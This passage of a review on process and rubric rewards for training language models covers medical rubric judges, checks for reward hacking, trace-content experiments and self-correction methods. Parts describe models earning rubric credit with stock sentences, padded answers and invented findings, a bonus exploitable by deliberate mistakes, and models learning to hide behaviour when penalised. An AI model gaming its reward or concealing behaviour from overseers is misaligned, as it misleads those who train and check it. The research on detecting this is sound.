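With the judge's scores, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.071, so training reinforces A, while B and C have no effect. Correcting the one award lowers the average to 0.625 and raises the standard deviation to 0.083. Training then discourages A the most and reinforces B and C.

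In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts, so if the judge gives Response A 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for content, the criterion scores 0. The method also rewrites vague criteria during training, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

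Compared with GRPO using a fixed rubric, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models. It raised scores on the hardest HealthBench questions by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Removing the content and evidence checks lowered one model's HealthBench score by 1.2 points. But a variant of GRPO that left the rubric unchanged scored slightly higher than the full method on that model (13.3 against 13.0), so a different training algorithm could account for much of the gain. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once.

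### Rubrics that reward worse answers

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still favour a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel compare the original model with the medical model trained using the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

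The rubrics appear to mostly reward including content. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good answer should contain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this problem to adding up rubric points. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage of the detailed criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness, measured by physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers also became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question.

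When the reward is a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a missing decision. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The Wells rubric could have one group for the three criteria on findings, one for the rival diagnosis and one for the three criteria on the total, classification and test. A trace with an invented earlier DVT would lose all three points for the first group and score 4/7, or 57%, instead of 86%.

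Grouping also changes which improvements raise the score most. Suppose three criteria each carry a tenth of the total weight. Under a weighted sum, meeting any one of them adds 0.1. In a group, the response earns the combined 0.3 only if it meets all three, so meeting one adds an average of 0.3 times the chance that it meets the other two. If the other two have chances of 0.2 and 0.5, that average is 0.03. If both have a chance of 0.9, it is 0.24. The model therefore gains more from completing a nearly finished group than from an isolated mention.

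The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

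Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone does not explain the fall in appropriateness. A penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Giving the judge the unchanged list and asking for a single score worked about as well as ProRubric, except in science, where only ProRubric recovered much of the loss.

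ProRubric still scores 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. It still adds up points from different groups, and its answers are still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Changing only how the points combine recovered at most two-fifths of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults could explain much of the rest. The problem also depends on the task, since training on a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in creative and professional writing.

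### Warning signs during training

The clearest sign is a training score that rises while the score from a judge not used in training falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested Qwen3-8B on separate medical questions every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger model from another developer. Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31%, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. A constant difference in generosity between the judges could explain the gap, but not why the scores moved in opposite directions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so the team used it only for these checks.

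If the questions have known answers, accuracy can replace the second judge. In one case in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the training score stayed near 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers suspected responses were running out of space, so they doubled the length limit, but the collapse recurred.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs neither answers nor a second judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how probable the model would find the same text without the rubric:

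Δ = log p(response | question) − log p(response | question, rubric)

Both terms are averages per token. Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model comes to write without the rubric what it would write if shown it. With the weak judge, Δ stopped improving within 100 steps of the panel's peak, but the training score kept rising almost to the end.

Trace length and repeated phrases are even easier to track. Late in Yang, Guo and colleagues' training on science questions, every response reached the length limit, and most of the text consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Longer traces can also mean the model is doing more useful work, so it helps to track accuracy alongside length.

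A criterion that nearly all responses suddenly meet is also worth checking. If traces for unrelated patients all begin to name a rival diagnosis within a few training updates, the model may have found a stock sentence that the judge accepts. Reading twenty of the traces would probably show whether it has. Penalising such signs is risky, because the model may learn to conceal the behaviour ("Deciding whether to reward reasoning that overseers will read").

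### Remedies and their costs

Two further remedies change how the rubric is applied. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to extract a value from the response, and a program then compares that value with the target. The language model never sees the target, so it cannot copy the answer. For the Wells patient, it would look for the total in the trace without knowing that the right total is 3. Criteria that a program can't check still go to a judge. If the response fails an essential criterion, the whole reward is set to zero.

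Yu and colleagues tested the grader on responses designed to fool it. It gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the grader could see the targets. In training on questions about images, the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than an outcome reward.

Yang, Guo and colleagues leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no stock phrase earns points every time. They score all responses to a question on the same reduced rubric, which keeps the scores comparable. Omitting about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect, because when two criteria reward the same thing, the chance of omitting both is only about a quarter. Omitting near-duplicates together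 worked better. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered the medical score to 27.0.

| Remedy | Extra cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | A more expensive model grades every response | The panel still rejected 15–28% of new credit |
| Penalties for redundancy and repetition (Nie and colleagues) | None overall: the full method took 29.3 GPU-hours, against 35.6 for plain GRPO, because traces were shorter | True but irrelevant sentences |
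| Three scores per criterion and rubric revision (Fan and Yoon) | Two more scores per criterion, a second version of each question, and regular rubric checks | Little advantage over some other training algorithms |
| Grouped criteria (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | One pass by a language model before training; the researchers did not measure the judge's cost | Appropriateness below the untrained model |
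| Extraction and program checks (Yu and colleagues) | Training a grader on 18,251 examples | Undeserved credit for 18% of adversarial cases |
| Random omission of criteria (Yang, Guo and colleagues) | No extra judge calls | A slower decline |

Stopping training early may be better than some of these. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' experiment, the best checkpoints trained without omitting any criteria scored 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, higher than the averages late in training with omission. Picking the best of many checkpoints inflates those figures a little, but the gap in science is ten points. A team that can run occasional checks with a stronger judge could keep the checkpoint where performance peaks. Random omission is more useful to a team that can't tell where the peak is.

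## Checking whether more answers are right

If a model answers more questions correctly after training with a step reward, the expert procedure in the reward may be the reason. But reinforcement learning on answers alone also raises accuracy, and so can longer traces, a signal that covers more of the training questions, or a lucky run. Pan and colleagues add the choice of algorithm, data selection and sampling settings to the possible causes, and conclude that reported gains are often difficult to interpret and even harder to reproduce.

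### What a fair test needs

The baseline has to be a model trained with an outcome reward, not the untrained model, and both trained models have to start from the same weights and train on the same questions. They should also use the same amount of compute, which is harder to arrange because FaithMed's step reward needed a judge call for every step, while an outcome-only baseline needs none. A stricter comparison would use the baseline's leftover compute to generate more responses per question, which would also leave fewer questions without an update.

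Researchers should train each model several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a small maze-solving model twice, changing only the seed. It solved 56.2% of the test mazes with one seed and 64.9% with the other. They trained from scratch, and fine-tuning an existing model probably varies less, but many of the gains reported for step rewards are much smaller than this 8.7-point gap. Small tests add more noise. If a model with a true success rate of 10% answers each question on a 30-question exam once, its score has a standard error of 5.5 points.

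The test should include tasks unlike the training questions, because a model can learn the quirks of a dataset. Researchers at China's Hefei Institutes of Physical Science propose measuring the gap between a model trained on ordinary data and one trained directly on the test data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' announcement, *New Frameworks Improve Large Language Model Reasoning Reliability* (2026), reports that they also found step graders reduced reliance on shortcuts compared with outcome graders, but it gives no figures.

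Finally, the experiment should include a control that rewards steps unrelated to the expert procedure. A trainer could reward one model for going through the ten Wells items and another for going through an equally long checklist for pneumonia. If both became equally good at recognising clots, the Wells items could not be the cause of the improvement. A simpler control assigns step scores at random, but it is weaker because random scores don't teach the model to write orderly traces.

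Several of the studies described earlier compared a process reward with an outcome reward. Their other controls varied:

| Study | Baseline | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning (Deng and colleagues) | Outcome reward | One similarity score for the whole solution |
| Gradient similarity (Zheng and colleagues) | Outcome reward | Ten training runs |
| FaithMed (Zhang and colleagues) | Outcome reward | The same rubric marks, averaged over the whole response |
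| MedCEG | Outcome reward after the same fine-tuning | Three benchmarks unlike the training data |
| Clinical-R1 (Gu and colleagues) | Outcome reward and basic format | Two exams not used in training |
| RLCER (Sheng and colleagues) | Outcome reward | Science questions as well as mathematics; random scores |

RLCER's random scores are the closest thing to a control for irrelevant steps, but they can't show whether an expert's steps are better than equally orderly steps from the wrong procedure.

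### The early comparisons and DeepSeek-R1

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. Both led to similar final accuracy, and feedback on answers needed less labelling. However, models trained on answers alone made more errors in the traces that led to correct answers.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used human labels to train a step grader for harder mathematics. It was better than an outcome grader at picking the correct solution from many attempts. But the step grader only chose among finished solutions, so the model that wrote them could not adapt to it. A grader can be useful for selection and still fail as a training reward, as the empty one-sentence solutions in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment showed.

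DeepSeek did not use step graders to train its reasoning model R1, released in 2025. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how an initial version, R1-Zero, learned by GRPO from fixed rules that checked only the answer and the format. DeepSeek's researchers said that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to label reliably, and that using a learned grader can lead to reward hacking. They also hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit a model's exploration, and that unrestricted reinforcement learning can better encourage new reasoning abilities to emerge.

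R1-Zero's success shows that a large model can learn to reason well without step rewards, but not that step rewards would have made it worse. Testing the hypothesis would require training an equally large model on the same questions with a step reward.

A smaller experiment suggests that human problem-solving patterns can also widen the range of approaches available to a model. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used advice from mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler ones. The researchers had Llama 3.2-3B solve about 7,000 school problems in up to 64 ways each, fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions, then trained it with GRPO. Compared with GRPO alone, this raised the chance of at least one right answer in 64 tries by 2.3 to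 6.6 percentage points on six harder mathematics benchmarks. The method also did better than fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions without Pólya's advice before GRPO, so extra fine-tuning doesn't explain the whole gain.

Accuracy depended on the number of patterns. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on one solution per question lowered the model's average single-try accuracy from 11.1% to 9.3%, while fine-tuning on 64 raised it to 11.5%. For a fixed amount of training data, several approaches to each question worked better than one approach to more questions. These results are compatible with DeepSeek's worry about imposing one way of reasoning, but they don't concern process rewards, because the training applied Pólya's advice through the examples and used GRPO to reward the answers.

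### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K school arithmetic with five different rewards and otherwise identical settings. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than one and a half times as long as the reference. They combined it with the outcome reward as follows:

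R = λ × process + (1 − λ) × outcome

| Weight of the process reward (λ) | Accuracy on 1,319 test questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% |

The ten-point difference between the two pure rewards is about five times the standard error due to the choice of questions, but it could still partly reflect differences between training runs. The result for λ = 0.1 is a reason to suspect this, because adding a small amount of helpful step feedback should not make the model worse. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but repeated runs could show whether the drop is real. The process reward is also partly tied to the answer, since the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces it.

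The traces did not improve along with the answers. In their abstract, Palandye and colleagues describe the process-trained model's steps as more valid, but their detailed results suggest the opposite. On 45 selected questions, 22% of its traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. The process-trained model wrote long traces that repeated steps and sometimes contradicted themselves. A mixed reward with λ = 0.9 gave 60% valid traces and nearly the same accuracy as the process reward alone. With only 45 questions, the gap between 22% and 40% could be chance, but these results give no evidence that the most accurate model wrote the best reasoning.

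*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compares different weights for a reward for matching a reference trace in logic problems. With a weight of zero, which left only the outcome reward, training made the model worse at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts, than it was before reinforcement learning. This happened with both mixtures of training data. A weight of 0.2 restored performance. However, in its main comparisons the study counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning also passes verification. If the researchers used that measure here too, the trace reward had a built-in advantage.

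### Accuracy and grounding in GRACE

A model can give better answers while its reasoning traces are less well grounded in the evidence. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) studied questions that a model can answer from supplied passages. Some questions required the model to connect facts from several passages, and others required it to apply the logic of a short argument. The researchers call a step faithful if it has evidence grounding, meaning that the passages support or logically imply it.

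They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO. One reward measured the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The other gave equal weight to this overlap and the share of steps that a 4-billion-parameter grader labelled as grounded. Both also penalised bad formatting. The last column is the average grounding score from a larger judge model, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Model and reward | Logic questions | Multi-passage questions | Grounding |
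|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, no training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| 1.7B, answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| 1.7B, answer and step reward | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 |
| 4B, no training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| 4B, answer reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| 4B, answer and step reward | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 |
| 8B, no training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| 8B, answer reward | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 |
| 8B, answer and step reward | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 |

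With the answer reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose but its grounding fell by 4.1 points. Adding the step reward raised both. Grounding also fell with the answer reward in the 8-billion-parameter model, but not in the 4-billion-parameter one.

The two rewards gave the same results for about the first 400 of the 4-billion-parameter model's 2,000 training steps. The answer-only run then levelled off, while the run with the step reward kept improving for longer and stayed one to two points ahead. Pham and colleagues think step feedback becomes more useful once the model has learned most of what it can from the answer reward.

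A second judge, from the Gemma 4 family, gave similar grounding scores. But the scores are not fully independent of the training, because Qwen3.5-27B and a Gemma 4 model also helped label the examples used to train the step grader. The model may therefore have learned what these judges accept. On GRACE's human-labelled test, which deliberately includes difficult cases, the two judges had F1 scores of 75 and 77 out of 100. The accuracy gains don't depend on the judges, but they are small, come from one reported run per setting, and were measured on the same kinds of questions used in training.

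### Training on irrelevant traces

A group at Arizona State University that includes Subbarao Kambhampati has questioned whether the content of a trace matters at all. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues studied mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, where a program can check every step. A search algorithm called A* solved each maze and printed a record of the squares it considered, each with its distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The researchers then trained models to write this record, followed by the path.

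They compared three kinds of training text for the same mazes: the correct path alone, the path with the correct trace, and the path with a trace from a different maze. The third kind looks like A* output but is unrelated to the maze being solved. They trained the small model, which had about 380 million parameters, from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The larger model was Qwen3-8B, already trained on ordinary text, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes with the traces written in English. None of the training mazes had loops.

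| Training text | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small model, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Small model, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

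For the small model, irrelevant traces worked about as well as correct ones, and both worked far better than none. In another set of small models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, those trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained on correct traces. The advantage held with a second random seed. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. The researchers suggest that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

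The results for Qwen3-8B support a different conclusion. Training on swapped traces did no better than training on the path alone in any column above, and correct traces were 23 points better than swapped ones on mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise that swapped traces still greatly improved on the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of the familiar mazes, but so did training on the path alone. They note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format.

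Outcome rewards did little to make the traces valid. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the small models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. In the model trained on correct traces for random-wall mazes, accuracy there rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On loop-free mazes, the model trained on correct traces kept nearly all its traces valid, and the swapped model reached 99.5% accuracy with no valid traces.

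Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test on questions about supplied text. Their traces named the type of question and the relevant fact, and in the corrupted version both were wrong. Training on correct traces gave better answers than training on incorrect ones in four of seven combinations of model and dataset, and worse answers in three. Training on the answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven. The models may be able to answer these questions without a trace, in which case neither kind of trace could help much.

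They also asked 100 people to rate different traces, and people found the short rule-based traces much easier to understand than long traces from DeepSeek-R1. But training on the long traces gave most of the models their best accuracy. The traces differed in length, style and the ability of the model that wrote them, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. The results suggest that a trace written for a reader may not be the best text to train on.

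### When the content of the steps matters

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, by some of the same researchers, suggests that content matters more as problems get longer. Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems. In one example, the model has to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given the number of manatees and the organs in each. Every quantity depends on earlier ones in a known way, so a program can check the trace. The training problems had up to 15 operations.

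| Training trace | All lengths in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the model trained on swapped traces learned almost nothing that worked on long problems. Its 82% average within the training range comes mainly from short problems. The model trained without traces did even better, so irrelevant traces did not help in this task.

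Scrambling did surprisingly little damage at first. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, the model matched the one trained on correct traces, though none of its own traces passed the check. Scrambling reorders the words and numbers without removing them, so the model can still use the correct intermediate values in later sentences. A likely explanation is that the model needs those values in the trace but not in a readable argument.

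Even training on perfect traces did not guarantee valid ones. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 0.5% on problems with 15. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had the correct format and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of valid steps when the problem is harder than those in training.

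These experiments show that when a model trained on expert traces does better than one trained on answers alone, the expertise in the traces may not be the cause. Valmeekam and colleagues got the same kind of gain from traces of the wrong maze. But the content of the traces did matter on long word problems and, for Qwen3-8B, on unfamiliar mazes.

The experiments also tested example texts, not step rewards. A grader that rewards correct intermediate results may help for the same reason that scrambled traces do, by getting the model to write down useful values. For the Wells score, this would mean that recording the right findings and total matters more than setting them out as a doctor would. Rewarding Wells-style traces that use another patient's findings would help test this. The section "Testing whether the trace reflects the decision" covers the separate question of whether the model uses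 what it writes.

### Where process rewards have helped

The evidence for process rewards is clearest on problems that the model rarely solves. Step matching gave Deng and colleagues' model a small gain on problems where an outcome reward produced none. On easier problems, the advantage can disappear. In Fanconi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, an outcome reward worked much better than a learned reward for each token.

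Process rewards have also helped small models, including the half-billion-parameter model in Palandye and colleagues' study, but it is less clear that small models benefit more than large ones. FaithMed's gain was larger for the smaller of its two models, but RLCER's was larger for the bigger one. In GRACE, adding the step reward improved answers by an average of about 1.8 points at all three sizes. Researchers mostly test small models because they cost less to train, so we can infer little about how the effect changes with size from the concentration of positive results in small models.

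In fields without checkable answers, the argument for process rewards is mainly practical. No program can give an outcome reward for a treatment plan or an essay, so a rubric may be the only signal available. The rubric often also serves as the test, which makes the improvement hard to judge. A more informative test would compare the trained model's advice with the preferences of doctors who haven't seen the rubric.

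Very little of this evidence comes from models near the frontier. The controlled comparisons here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has hundreds of billions. As Puduppully and colleagues point out, the published recipes for R1 and for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rely mainly on outcome rewards. Those recipes worked for two developers in 2025, but they don't provide a matched comparison. A two-point gain in a small model is also a poor basis for predicting how a step reward would affect a model a hundred times larger.

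## Checking whether the model corrects its own mistakes

A model can answer more questions correctly after training because it makes fewer mistakes or because it corrects more of them. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. The difference matters most on unfamiliar cases, where even a well-trained model will sometimes get a step wrong.

### Three things called self-correction

Researchers use "self-correction" for three different abilities:

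- *Changing course within a trace.* The model gives the Wells patient two points, notices that it overlooked the oedema, and continues with three.
- *Revising a finished answer when asked.* The model has answered "DVT unlikely", and a user asks it to review the answer without saying whether it is right.
- *Repairing an error after outside feedback.* A program reports that the points don't add up, or a doctor tells the model that it is wrong.

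Noticing an error is often the hardest part of correcting it, and outside feedback does this for the model. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own work without a correct answer to compare it with. A model that repairs a program after a failed test may therefore still be poor at finding its own mistakes.

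A model can write "wait, let me check", then repeat the same reasoning and keep the same wrong answer, so such phrases are not evidence of any of these abilities. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) located every point at which eight reasoning models reached a possible answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of the passages between one such answer and the next confirmed the earlier answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This method misses errors that a model repairs before it reaches any answer, so the models may correct themselves more often than these figures suggest.

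### Counting repairs and new mistakes

A useful test counts both the wrong answers the model fixes during revision and the right answers it spoils. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 120 right. It then reviews every answer, fixing 12 of the 80 wrong ones (a fix rate of 15%) and spoiling 15 of the 120 right ones (a spoil rate of 12.5%). The model now has 117 right answers, so its accuracy has fallen from 60% to 58.5%, even though its fix rate is higher than its spoil rate.

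In general, the change in accuracy is

f × (1 − a) − s × a

where a is the accuracy before revision, f is the fix rate and s is the spoil rate. A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. With a fix rate of 15%, a model that starts at 60% accuracy benefits from revision only if it spoils fewer than 10% of its right answers. One that starts at 90% has to spoil fewer than 1.7%.

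Some papers divide both counts by the total number of questions instead, which would give 6% and 7.5% in this example.

Revision also takes extra computation, which the model could have used to answer the question again from scratch. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems. Several copies of ChatGPT that criticised one another's solutions were right 83.0% of the time after two rounds and nine responses. A majority vote over nine independent responses was right 88.2% of the time.

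### From prompting to training

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer without outside feedback, and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds.

Earlier studies had reported gains from similar prompts, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop prompting the model. The model was never asked to revise a first answer that was right, so the spoil rate was zero by design. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in the same way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without them, it fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably assess whether their reasoning was right.

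A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained this ability directly with a method called SCoRe. They first tried supervised fine-tuning on wrong solutions paired with right ones, but this helped little. The fine-tuned model learned to correct the original model's mistakes but not its own, which had changed during training. It also tended to leave its answers almost unchanged.

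Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts had the second problem too, because a model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and then repeating it. SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also receives a bonus:

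bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the second attempt receives a reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for failing to correct a wrong one, and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

A model might exploit this bonus by making a mistake on purpose. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, while two right answers earn 2. There is little sign of this, because first-attempt accuracy rose in mathematics and fell only slightly in programming, from 53.7% to 52.4%.

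The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. The last two columns are percentages of all problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, with right–right pairs added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
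| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. The model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. Of the 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. After training, the model had fewer wrong answers to fix, but the share it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

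Kumar and colleagues also trained a model with reinforcement learning on single answers. It got 61.8% right at the first attempt but 59.4% after revision. SCoRe's accuracy after revision was 2.6 points higher than this model's first-attempt accuracy. Revision helped SCoRe more in programming, where they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro and accuracy rose from 52.4% at the first attempt to 64.6% at the second.

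### Rewarding checks and second attempts

SCoRe needs a prompt to start the revision. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to check and retry within a single response. They began with supervised fine-tuning on constructed traces of up to four attempts, each followed by a check. They took the failed attempts from the model's own earlier responses and excluded them from the training loss, so the model learned to write the checks and the final solution but not the errors.

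They then compared two rewards. The outcome reward gave +1 if the last answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The process reward scored every attempt this way, and also gave each check +1 if its verdict was true and −1 if it was false. For example, a check that approved a wrong Wells total would get −1. Only the verdict counted, so an empty check that approved a right answer would still get +1.

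In the next table, the rates are shares of the wrong and right first answers, respectively.

| Model and training | Fix rate | Spoil rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuning only | 20.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, process reward | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, outcome reward | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuning only | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, process reward | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, outcome reward | 13.6% | 1.0% |

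The spoil rate fell in every case, and the fix rate roughly doubled for the mathematics model. But the process reward had no clear advantage over the outcome reward. It made the mathematics model's verdicts more accurate (from 61.6% to 74.6%), but the checks caught a slightly smaller share of wrong answers (from 66.8% to 64.8%). Because most of this model's answers are right, it can make its verdicts more accurate by approving more answers, without getting better at finding errors.

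The outcome-trained model also fixed more wrong answers and spoiled fewer correct ones on two tests outside mathematics. On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that need several steps, its fix rate rose from 19.2% to 25.0%. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, it rose only from 6.3% to 7.3%.

*Multi-Layer GRPO* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for correcting its mistakes but does not score the checking itself. The model first answers a question and trains on the result with ordinary GRPO. It then receives the question again, together with its own response and a phrase such as "Wait, let me double-check that", and makes several new attempts. A program rewards the correct attempts. If the first answer and all the new attempts are wrong, the method discards the example.

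Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with this method scored 90.4% on 500 competition problems, compared with 80.9% for ordinary GRPO, and 95.6% on GSM8K, compared with 83.4%. Some of this gain comes from having a second attempt, so a fairer baseline would give the GRPO model one too. On the competition problems, prompting for a correction raised accuracy to 87.5%, and training on the repairs then added 2.9 points.

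Ding and colleagues also report that only 0.1% of the competition problems went from right to wrong. But this figure compares prompted correction with trained correction, so it doesn't show how many right first answers the complete process made wrong. We therefore can't compare it with SCoRe's 1.4%.

### Changes of mind within a trace

DeepSeek's researchers highlighted an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the model interrupted itself to re-evaluate a solution. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such moments help. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and collected over a million traces at different stages of training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a real change of strategy, not just a word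 like "wait".

Only 6.31% of the traces contained a change of strategy. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, traces with a change of strategy were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the rest. This gap is misleadingly large because about four-fifths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When the researchers compared traces for the same problem, those with a change of strategy were still about 8 percentage points less accurate. Changing strategy did not become helpful later in training.

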